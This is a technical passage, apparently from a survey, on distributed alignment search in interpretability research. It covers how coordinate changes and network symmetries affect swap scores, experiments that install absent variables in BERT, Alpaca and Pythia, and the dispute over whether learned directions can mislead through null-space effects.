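The oblique swap uses w = (1, −1) and r = (1, 0), which makes the projection

APA⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 0]

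This intervention measures p by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, then changes only the first coordinate. In the last row of the table, it moves (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the answer becomes True. It gets all 16 pairs right.

The failure is unfortunate because it occurs when the swap installs the absent feature, which is the case that tests whether the absence mattered. For base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), the orthogonal swap leaves the answer at False, as if the absence had made no difference. Splitting the score into the four cells of the previous section gives 3/4 for absent → present and 4/4 for each of the other three.

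But one pair in 16 is a small difference, and it depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 1.4 instead of 1.5, the network would still compute the same conjunction, and an orthogonal swap at −35° would get all 16 pairs right. That swap would still copy some of q along with p, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the variables are cleanly separated. IIA counts only whether the final answer is on the correct side of the threshold. The example proves that a harmless rewriting can change the best score, but it doesn't show how often this matters in a trained network.

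### Which changes real networks permit

Any invertible matrix gives a new set of coordinates for describing a hidden state. Some of these changes of coordinates are symmetries of the network, meaning that its weights can absorb them to give another network with the same architecture and outputs. These changes matter more, because training could in principle have produced either network.

Karasan (2026) argues in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that if a measurement of hidden states is meant to describe the function a model computes, it must give the same result under every change of coordinates that the architecture can absorb. Karasan tested parallel analysis, which estimates how many dimensions of the data are significant by comparing them with data in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately. In one comparison, changing the coordinates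 altered the estimate in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the variances along the principal directions stayed exactly the same. The estimate changed because the effect of the shuffling depends on the choice of coordinates. Rerunning the analysis in the same coordinates with a new random seed changed none of 1,200 decisions based on it.

Does standard DAS meet this requirement? That depends on where in the network the swap takes place.

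In many recent language models, each layer reads the residual stream through RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalizing a rotated state gives the same result as rotating the normalized state. A shear changes the lengths of different states by different factors, so the weights can't compensate for it. The symmetry that *ARO* describes therefore covers rotations but not general invertible maps. Every rotation turns one orthogonal projection into another, so the best score for standard DAS is well defined here.

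RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay attached to individual coordinates, and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations or reflections that preserve this form are reorderings of the coordinates with optional sign flips. Multiplying the gains into the weights that follow allows all the other rotations again. This changes the weights but not the residual stream, so it does not affect a swap.

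Sweeney's experiments show that an individual coordinate's name or sign means little. When the coordinates were reordered and some signs flipped, steering vectors converted to the new coordinates kept their effects to within 0.0001, but the lists of their ten largest coordinates before and after had no overlap. Sweeney also moved a small trained add-on from one copy of a model to a relabelled one. With the full conversion, its accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 originally, but it dropped to 0.523 when the conversion reordered the coordinates without flipping their signs. An explanation that relies on coordinate 17 being inactive would need the same conversion, whereas Sweeney notes that analyses of subspaces do not depend on the order or signs of the coordinates.

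Some models use LayerNorm instead, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. Karasan therefore allows only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, remove this restriction by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights, so that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm and all rotations are allowed. Both versions use only rotations and reflections, so orthogonal projections remain orthogonal.

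An attention head multiplies the state at each position by a value matrix, takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. No non-linear function acts on the value vectors between the two matrices, so inserting a rotation after the value matrix and its inverse before the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses such rotations to find coordinates in which the numbers can be stored with less precision.

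Any invertible matrix works, for the same reason as in a linear network. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give the general form in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If weight matrix W₂ is applied directly after W₁, then W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁ for any invertible matrix A. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) includes a separate invertible matrix of this kind for each head among the symmetries of multi-head attention.

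Two real attention heads could therefore differ by the shear in the example. If one head's value vector holds (p, q), the other's holds (p + q, q), and their output matrices compensate for the difference, the two heads do exactly the same thing. Yet the best orthogonal swap of one dimension scores 16 out of 16 in the first head and 15 in the second, so standard DAS on value vectors fails Karasan's requirement. An investigator could use an oblique swap instead, or perform the swap on what the head adds to the residual stream, where the invertible matrix cancels. This cancellation is also why Theus and colleagues treat the product of the value and output matrices as the standard description of that part of the head.

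**ReLU units.** A non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately permits far fewer changes of coordinates. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that ReLU permits only reorderings and positive rescalings of the neurons. These are the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x.

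1. Let x be −1 in place i and zero elsewhere. The right-hand side is zero, so no entry in column i of A can be negative.
2. Let x be +1 in place i and zero elsewhere. This shows that column i of B equals column i of A.
3. Let x be +1 in place i and −1 in place j. Then ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) = aᵢ, where aᵢ and aⱼ are columns of A. If aᵢ has a positive entry in some row, aⱼ must have a zero in that row.

So each row of A has just one non-zero entry, which is positive. A must be a reordering combined with positive rescalings.

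Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on image classifiers. They transformed the input to one layer's ReLU units, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers to adapt. The networks recovered much better from reorderings and rescalings than from random rotations. In a separate experiment, rotating the basis of a ResNet-50 reduced the share of units that matched a human concept, but not in a version with no activation function where the rotation was applied. These results support treating neurons as special where a ReLU acts, but not everywhere in a network.

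An experimenter can still swap along a rotated direction at ReLU units, because the state is rotated back before the network continues. The small symmetry group only means that there are fewer equivalent networks to consider. Some of these differ by a rescaling of individual neurons, which can change whether two directions are perpendicular. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the second coordinate turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are not. Rescaling can therefore change the verdict for a subspace that mixes neurons, though not for one made up of whole neurons.

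This list covers linear changes that keep the number of neurons fixed. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) considers networks with spare units, which can also add or duplicate features without changing the function. Splitting one neuron into two identical copies has the same effect on angles as multiplying it by √2. The paper also shows that choosing the smallest-norm weights can remove this ambiguity under certain conditions.

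| Place in the network | Changes of coordinates that the weights can absorb | Do orthogonal swaps stay orthogonal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Those that keep (1, 1, …, 1) in place, or all of them after moving the subtraction | Yes |
| Value vectors in an attention head | Any invertible linear map | Not in general |
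| ReLU units | Reorderings and positive rescalings | Always for reorderings, but not always for rescalings |
| Sigmoid units | Reorderings | Yes |

The residual stream is the best place for standard DAS, because directions that are orthogonal there in one network remain orthogonal in every equivalent network. But it is still an assumption that the network stores its variables in orthogonal directions, even if that assumption means the same thing in every equivalent network.

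We could also count two models as the same network if they behave identically. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the final-layer states of two such models are related, under standard assumptions, by an invertible linear map and a shift. The linear map need not be a rotation, so a result meant to hold for every model with the same behaviour would also have to hold under shears.

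### Keeping the variables apart

An invertible change of coordinates preserves the results of interventions, provided the interventions are translated in the same way as the states. Geiger and colleagues prove this in *Causal Abstraction*, where they call such a change a bijective translation. In the sheared example, "set p to 0" becomes "make the first coordinate equal to the second". The translated intervention has the same effect, but it no longer sets one coordinate to a fixed value.

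Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine which changes of coordinates preserve this simpler kind of intervention. They divide the coordinates into blocks and define a constructive abstraction as a high-level model in which each variable depends on one block, so that setting the block sets the variable. Their theorem identifies the largest class of changes that preserves every constructive abstraction on the given blocks. Each change in this class applies an invertible map, possibly non-linear, within each block, then reorders the coordinates while keeping track of which block each one belongs to.

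These changes are safe because one can undo them block by block and then read off each variable as before. For the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider the high-level model that retains the complete value of every block. If this model still holds after the change, each old block must be computable from a single new one, so the change cannot mix blocks.

Their counterexample is the change (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂), where the variables are 0 or 1 and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. It is the shear from the 15-of-16 example with addition replaced by ⊕. After the change, setting x₁ to 0 requires copying the second coordinate into the first, and recovering x₁ requires both coordinates.

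A change of coordinates outside the class can still preserve a particular abstraction. Take four such variables, with x₁ ⊕ x₂ as one high-level variable and x₃ ⊕ x₄ as the other. Replacing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks, but x₁ ⊕ x₂ stays the same because the two x₃ terms cancel. Mixing blocks therefore doesn't automatically invalidate a claim about a particular absence, so the investigator has to check that claim.

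The theorem is closely related to the condition for orthogonal swaps, since both allow changes within the part to replace and within the part to hold fixed. The theorem then permits reordering the coordinates, whereas DAS permits any rotation because it learns which axes to use. But the theorem has strict assumptions: both models are deterministic, the abstraction is exact, the blocks are given, and interventions set whole blocks. An investigator can't use it to determine whether a trained language model has such blocks.

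Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct data. They trained a reference model and ten others, four of which reconstructed the data accurately enough to test. Edits to a block in the reference model transferred to these four with errors of at most 0.012, relative to the variance of the data. The data were synthetic and the architecture matched the process that generated them, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it provides evidence about language models.

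Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define abstraction for cases where the variables are not stored in separate neurons. They point out that earlier work had introduced distributed interventions without defining the corresponding kind of abstraction. In their definition, an invertible map first translates the network into an intermediate model, keeping its inputs separate from its other variables and introducing no causal loops. The high-level model must then be an ordinary abstraction of the intermediate model, with separate groups of variables. They call the abstraction iso-constructive if it covers all settings of these groups and iso-interchange if it covers only swaps between runs.

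An iso-interchange abstraction fits DAS better because DAS only inserts values taken from a source run. The definition doesn't require the invertible map to be a rotation, so oblique swaps also qualify. Orthogonality is therefore a restriction on the search in standard DAS, not part of what it means for a network to carry a variable.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues that if an explanation changes between two internal descriptions that produce the same behaviour, the change is due to the interpreter's choice of description and not to the model. The paper objects that the proposal doesn't spell out how violating this invariance would make an existing method fail. The 15-of-16 example shows one way this can happen. The shear makes the right swap oblique, which standard DAS can't express, so for one pair of inputs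 the search finds no effect from installing a missing condition.

A general way to avoid this kind of failure is to use a class of alignment maps that contains the inverse of each map and the composition of any two. If A is a change of coordinates in this class and R is a permitted map for the state h, then RA⁻¹ is also permitted and does the same job for the state Ah, so the best score can't change. If the class consists of rotations, the verdict is independent of rotations. Allowing all invertible linear maps makes it independent of shears as well, so the sheared network gets its 16 out of 16. The argument would extend to non-linear maps, but each enlargement of the class also gives the search more ways to produce a high score.

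## What experiments on present-or-absent variables have found

Few researchers have designed DAS experiments to study absence, but several experiments swap the values of variables that have a natural absent value, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or whether a column in an addition produces a carry. These swaps often have the effect that the high-level model predicts. However, the published scores average over swaps that install the absent value and those that install the present one, so most of the scores are weaker evidence about absence than they appear.

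### Negation in BERT

The sentence task from the earlier sections comes from MoNLI (Monotonicity Natural Language Inference), a collection of sentence pairs, about half of which contain a negation. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 of these pairs, and it then answered every training and test pair correctly. At each of three layers, they looked for two subspaces, one for negation and one for the word relation, in the hidden state of a special marker that BERT adds to the input. They chose this marker because BERT computes its answer from the marker's state in the last layer.

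The table gives the IIA on the training examples for the best of three runs.

| Dimensions for each variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Closest choice of neurons | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At layer 9, swapping 256-dimensional subspaces gives an IIA of 1.00. The two subspaces together take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, but 64 dimensions for each variable are enough to reach 0.96, so the result doesn't depend on replacing most of the state.

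At layer 7, the IIA never exceeds 0.67. A separate search for the word relation alone reached 0.91 at this layer, which suggests that most of the failures involve negation. The marker's state may not contain the negation yet, since attention in the next two layers can still bring it over from other words. If so, installing "no negation" in the marker's state at layer 7 has little effect because the later layers still pick up the "not" from those words.

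For the bottom row, Geiger and colleagues replaced each rotated axis with the neuron it most resembles, using each neuron only once. The resulting IIA was 0.51, about what guessing would achieve. So the choice of axes matters in a real language model as well as in the two-neuron example. But these are the neurons closest to the learned rotation, and another set might do better. The paper also reports a brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring neurons, but it prints the same nine scores for BERT as for a different network on a different task, so these figures can't show whether another set would do better.

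### A relation that was really two words

The word relation on its own also had an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9, but BERT had probably not computed a relation by then. Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation that picks out the relation's subspace and trained a second rotation inside it to find a part, half the size of the subspace, that carries the identity of just one of the two words. Swapping that part gave an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98.

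Suppose the base premise contains "car" and the hypothesis contains "taxi", so the answer without a negation is "neutral". If a swap replaces "taxi" with "vehicle" from a source sentence, the answer should become "entails", because a car is a vehicle. A subspace that held only whether the first word entails the second couldn't support this swap, because the new answer depends on both "vehicle" from the source and "car" from the base.

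Geiger and colleagues conclude that the apparent representation of the relation was a "data structure" containing the identities of two words. The original swap worked because copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between them. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine the variable's effect on the answer, but not that the network has already computed the variable.

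The same doubt applies to negation. Geiger and colleagues report no second search inside the negation subspace, so it might encode only whether a negation is present, or something more specific, such as which negating word occurred. Installing "no negation" could change the answer in the same way in either case, but in the second it would be more accurate to say that BERT gave its answer because a particular word was missing.

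Some relations do not split in this way. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network with three layers of ReLU units to take two pairs of objects and output True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, but (A, B, C, C) is False. The high-level model has one variable for whether the left pair is equal and another for the right pair. In a network with 16 units per layer, swaps at layer 1 had an IIA of 1.00 when each variable had eight dimensions, which together fill the layer. With two dimensions per variable, the IIA was 0.97. The best choice of neurons reached 0.73.

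When Geiger and colleagues searched the left-equality subspace for the identity of the first object, the IIA was about 0.5, which is chance. They take this as evidence that the network has learned an abstract equality relation. The search also failed when it covered the whole of layer 1. Either the network has discarded the identities by that point, or it stores them in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

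At layer 3, the IIA for the two equality variables was also about 0.5. The network has presumably combined them into an answer by then, so neither can be replaced separately. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports a sharper drop in Llama-3.1-8B, on questions such as which month comes six months after August. Swapping the starting month worked almost every time just before one feed-forward step in layer 18, but the IIA was about 80 points lower just after it. A swap may therefore fail because the experimenter tried it too late in the network, even if the variable mattered earlier.

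High scores for two variables do not guarantee that the variables have separate subspaces. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* tests three explanations of how a model chooses a pronoun for someone in a story: it uses the pronoun the text gave that person, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotypical one for the person's occupation. The values are "he", "she" and "they", so none of them is an absent value. But the study usefully tests each learned subspace on data built to isolate the other explanations.

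In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for the person's own pronoun scored 0.94 on one dataset and 0.32 on another, and the subspace for the stereotype scored 0.81 and 0.39. The subspace for the most recent pronoun showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.53 and 0.90. The paper concludes that the first two subspaces overlap and that the third is distinct. An investigator who finds a subspace for "no negation" could run the same check against a subspace for sentence length.

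### Price limits in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tested a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, on a task with two conditions that can each hold or fail. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two given limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. One high-level model has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, and another adds a variable for whether it is below the upper limit. Of the two alternative models, one uses the midpoint of the limits and the other uses the pair of limits as a single value.

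The two models based on separate limits reached a best IIA of 0.90 (lower limit alone) and 0.86 (both limits), compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for the alternatives. They exceeded their random-rotation baseline by 0.40 and 0.36. The alternatives had a higher baseline and exceeded it by only 0.10 and 0.12.

The two limit variables appeared most clearly around layer 10, a token or two after the price, where the learned rotation had an IIA of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. In successful runs, Boundless DAS needed only 5–10% of the state for each variable, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions.

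Wu and colleagues also changed the task without retraining the rotation. They learned a subspace for the lower limit on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after. For the model with both limits, adding irrelevant text before the instruction and asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" each lowered the IIA from 0.86 to 0.83. The IIA for alignments found in an untrained network of the same size dropped to 0% in these checks. This is good evidence that the subspaces carry something more general than particular numbers or output words.

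The best IIA for the two-limit model was 0.71 even on prices that Alpaca classified wrongly. Alpaca may therefore make the comparisons in these cases too, and make its error in a later step.

### A missing licensor

In English, "any" and "ever" usually need a licensor, an expression such as a negation that makes them acceptable. "No consultant has shown any" can begin a grammatical sentence, but "The consultant has shown any" can't, so a speaker would use "some" instead. The sentence with "The" has no licensor, so it supplies the absent value.

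*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) includes four tasks of this kind among its 29 grammatical tasks. It tests Pythia language models, which were all trained on the same data, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each swap copies a single direction of the residual stream at one layer and word.

Their score is not IIA but a log odds-ratio. Let b be the word that fits the base sentence and s the word that fits the source. The score is

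log [ (p(b)/p(s) before the swap) × (p(s)/p(b) after the swap) ]

If "some" is four times as probable as "any" after "The", and the swap makes "any" nine times as probable as "some", the score is log 36, or 3.58. A score of zero means the swap did not change the odds. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the word position with the largest average effect, then averaged over layers.

The paper compares DAS with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of sentence from the hidden state. The probe's weight vector gives a direction for the swap, but unlike DAS, the probe is not trained on the model's output. The paper also repeats the training with "dog" and "give" as the target words, which are unrelated to licensors. The columns marked "after control" in the table show the results after subtracting the effect on these words at each position.

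| Model and task | Task accuracy | DAS | DAS after control | Probe | Probe after control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million, "any" | 0.56 | 5.62 | 2.15 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 14 million, "ever" | 0.38 | 5.50 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 6.9 billion, "any" | 0.96 | 10.46 | 1.16 | 3.73 | 4.13 |
| 6.9 billion, "ever" | 0.97 | 14.01 | 0.73 | 6.09 | 6.36 |

The smallest model barely beats chance on "any" and does worse than chance on "ever", yet DAS changes its odds by more than five points in both tasks. In the largest model, DAS has a larger effect than copying the whole state, but little of that effect remains after the control. A large DAS effect on its own is therefore poor evidence that a model tracks missing licensors.

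The probe results are more convincing. Swaps along the probe's direction do almost nothing in the smallest model, which has hardly learned the rule, but have a large effect in the model that has learned it. A score of 3.73 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 42. The control does not reduce this effect, so the probe's direction seems specific to the choice between words like "any" and "some".

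Arora and colleagues also mapped where the swaps work in the 1-billion-parameter model, using sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". The information about the licensor moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and to "landed" in the later ones. DAS and the probe identify largely the same places. During training, the model first learned to pass the information straight from the first word to the last, and later added the steps in between. An investigator who tested the wrong word at a given layer could easily conclude that the missing licensor made no difference.

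### Sentences with and without a filler

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. "I know that the man liked him" has no filler, so the verb needs an object after it. After "liked", a language model should therefore predict a full stop in the first sentence and a word like "him" in the second.

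In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven filler-gap constructions, including questions and relative clauses. In two of them, the sentence without a filler has nothing in the filler's place. For example, "Actually, the man liked the boy" lacks the filler found in "Actually, the boy the man liked". No word corresponds to the absent value, but a swap can still copy it from the hidden state at a later word.

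They learned one direction at each layer and word position in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and measured the same kind of log odds ratio. They also trained the direction on some constructions and tested it on others. If "no filler" in a question and "no filler" in a relative clause share a representation, a direction learned from one should also work in the other.

Two control tasks help to rule out simpler explanations. One is subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other contrasts verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, and has the same next words as the filler constructions, a full stop and "him". A direction that merely made a full stop more likely should work on the second control too. In single-clause sentences, transfer between filler constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at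 every word position. This is better evidence for a shared variable than a high score on the construction used for training, because DAS was not fitted to the new construction.

The shared variable seems to carry some information about which filler is present, as well as whether one is present. A direction learned from sentences about people ("who") worked less well on sentences about things ("what"), even within the same construction. Similarly, BERT's word-relation subspace carried the words themselves.

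Directions learned from one-clause sentences also transferred unevenly to longer sentences, such as those in which somebody says that the man liked someone. The directions worked on the first few words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence, then weakened at the first verb and recovered by the last verb.

Transfer was generally stronger from common constructions to rare ones. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) names topicalization, the pattern in "Actually, the boy the man liked", as a rare construction that benefits from this. But Boguraev and colleagues themselves list it as an exception, because surprisingly little transferred to it. They suggest that it shares too few features with the frequent constructions.

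### Installing an absence and installing a presence

An average over both swap directions can hide more in some tasks than in others. Simply damaging the network can look like removing a condition from a conjunction, but not like removing a negation in MoNLI. A network forced to answer "neutral" would be right on only about half the MoNLI swaps in either direction, if the two word relations are equally common. The same is true of the equality task if matching and non-matching pairs are equally common.

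The perfect score at layer 9 of BERT also leaves little room for hidden failures, because a score that rounds to 1.00 means an error rate of at most 0.5%. Even if only a tenth of the swaps replaced a negation with "no negation", and every error fell among them, those swaps would still have installed the absence correctly at least 95% of the time. The MoNLI result is therefore the best evidence here that a learned swap can install an absence in a trained language model.

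The 0.67 at layer 7 is much less informative. If the four combinations of base and source values were equally common, negation swaps could score 0.67 by always succeeding when the values agree, installing the absence 68% of the time and never installing the presence. They could also score 0.67 with those last two rates reversed. The reported figure also includes swaps of the word relation, so we cannot tell from it how well negation swaps worked in either direction.

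Alpaca's task is a conjunction, since the price has to satisfy both limits, and the direction matters more here. Suppose the base input has a price of $1 and limits of $2 and $6, and the source input has a price of $8 and limits of $1 and $5. Both answers are "no". If a swap copies only "above the lower limit" from the source, the answer should become "yes", because the base price is also below its upper limit. A subspace that carried the price itself would fail this test, because $8 is above the base's upper limit of $6.

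The same subspace could still pass many tests in the other direction. Replacing a price within the limits with one that is far too low gives "no", which is also the right answer after installing "not above the lower limit". Wu and colleagues do not report a separate score for pairs like the one with prices of $1 and $8, so an IIA of 0.90 does not show how often the swap succeeded on them.

For the missing licensor, Arora and colleagues trained and tested on every pair in both directions, then averaged the results. Using both directions balances the data, but averaging hides any difference between them. In the example with odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, a swap that gave the base sentence exactly the source's odds would score log 36, or about 3.58, in either direction. A difference between the directions would show that the swap had copied too little or too much. But an average of 3.58 could also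 come from 7.17 when the swap installs a licensor and zero when it removes one.

There is also a grammatical reason to expect a difference, since "any" is wrong without a licensor but acceptable, not required, with one. Boguraev and colleagues likewise average over their test sentences, although the presence and absence of a filler both constrain what follows the verb fairly strictly. In CausalGym, at least, scoring the two directions separately would require no new swaps, because the test set already contains each pair in both directions.

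## Swaps that work through unrelated directions

A swap can give the predicted answer every time and still copy a variable that the network never used. It can change the answer as long as the base and source states differ along the chosen direction and moving along that direction affects the output. If the network computes with the variable, one direction has both properties. But a search can also get both by choosing a direction between two others that each have only one.

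### Mixing a disconnected direction with a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this works with two perpendicular directions of length one. The first, u, is disconnected: it distinguishes the two inputs, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The second, t, is dormant: it has the same value for both inputs, although changing that value would change the output. The misleading direction is an equal mix of the two:

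v = (u + t)/√2

Write Δ for the difference h_s − h_b. Since t·Δ = 0, the difference along v is (u·Δ)/√2, and the swap gives

h′ = h_b + (v·Δ)v = h_b + ½(u·Δ)(u + t)

Only the movement along t has an effect, and the size of that movement depends on how much the inputs differ along u. A swap along u alone would change nothing downstream, and a swap along t alone would not move the state because the inputs do not differ along t. If v makes an angle α with u, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α. This is largest at 45°, so a search for the largest effect will push v towards an equal mix of u and t.

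Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The third neuron carries the number to the output, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying the third neuron from the source gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. Copying both of the first two neurons gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1. So a swap along one direction in the plane of these two neurons changes the output, even though copying both neurons does not.

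### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. According to earlier work on this task, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 read the signal and copy the other name. The feed-forward layer (MLP) in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

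They used DAS to learn one direction for name order inside this feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream just after it. The layer's 3,072 activations affect the rest of the network only through a 768 × 3,072 matrix, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. These make up the matrix's null space, the directions it sends to zero. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the row space. If a learned direction is faithful, its row-space part should work about as well as the whole direction.

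The table shows how much of GPT-2's preference for the correct name each swap removes, measured in log odds. A figure above 100% means the preference reverses on average. The last column gives the share of swaps after which GPT-2 outputs the repeated name. The residual stream has no null space common to everything that reads it, so its split uses the three heads that read the signal.

| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answers changed |
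| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Null-space part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

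In the feed-forward layer, swapping along the learned direction removes almost half of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, whereas copying the whole layer slightly increases that preference. Most of the learned direction's effect disappears when its null-space part is removed. In the residual stream, swapping along the learned direction has a similar effect with or without its null-space part, and so does copying the whole stream. The direction learned there has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the three reading heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

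Using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the feed-forward layer removed 62% of the preference. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its directions into a null-space part and a row-space part and swapped all the parts, so that the value of one part could no longer affect the other. The figure fell to 17%. For a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, it stayed at about 200% after the same treatment.

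The feed-forward layer may still represent name order in two subspaces whose effects cancel. The directions (u + t)/√2 and (u − t)/√2 would behave this way, since swapping along either one changes the output in opposite ways and swapping along both does nothing. Makelov and colleagues concede that their swaps can't exclude this, but they find it unlikely. One reason is an experiment in which they gave a copy of the layer random weights and trained DAS on its activations. They then measured how a swap changed the copy's output and added that change to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect than the original direction. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the swap's success seems to depend more on the layer's position in the network than on what it computes.

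### Does using the null space make a direction unfaithful?

Several of DAS's developers rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that using a null space is not in itself unfaithful. A network's states vary with its inputs and earlier layers, and there is no reason for that variation to be perpendicular to the null space of a later matrix.

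They support this with the three-neuron network. The third neuron's direction, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful, splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, Wu and colleagues calculate that using only the row-space part raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone accepts as faithful.

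But this result depends on the length of the row-space part, which is about 0.45. An orthogonal swap needs a vector of length one, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector to that length. Rescaling removes the loss, because the output becomes 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss worse.

The rescaled test has a different weakness, since it also accepts the misleading direction. The network has a single output, so its row space is a line, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling. The next table gives the outputs for both directions. In the last column, the first two neurons count as a separate component with its own null space.

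| Direction | Full swap | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled | Rescaled, with two components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Mix of the first two neurons | 5 | 2.6 | 5 | 1 |

Only the last column separates the two directions correctly. Without rescaling, the misleading direction does better than the faithful one. So the test works in this network only if we first decide which neurons belong together.

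Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that rotating the three hidden neurons gives an equivalent network in which the misleading direction is a neuron that carries the number from input to output, and the other two neurons are disconnected and dormant, respectively. Neither description of this small network is more correct than the other. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations inside the feed-forward layer with the residual stream that bypasses it. A transformer's weights cannot absorb that change, so the boundary between the two is more than a choice of notation.

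Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Without a swap, GPT-2 gets about 91.6% of answers right. Swapping along the learned direction in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they take as a failure to find anything. They distrust the log-odds measure because it can show a large effect when nothing important happens. For example, if the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, half the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer on its own.

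The two papers also disagree about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in GPT-2 XL that replaced one fact with another, such as the Eiffel Tower's location with the Colosseum's. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained and tested on the same pair only has to produce the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts.

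The reply is right that the name-order direction would not have misled an investigator who relied on IIA. It doesn't explain why copying one direction in a layer should have a much larger effect than copying the whole layer. A stronger case against DAS would need a swap with high accuracy on new examples.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides such a case. The first direction no longer has to be disconnected from the output, and it may carry a real feature that the network uses for another purpose.

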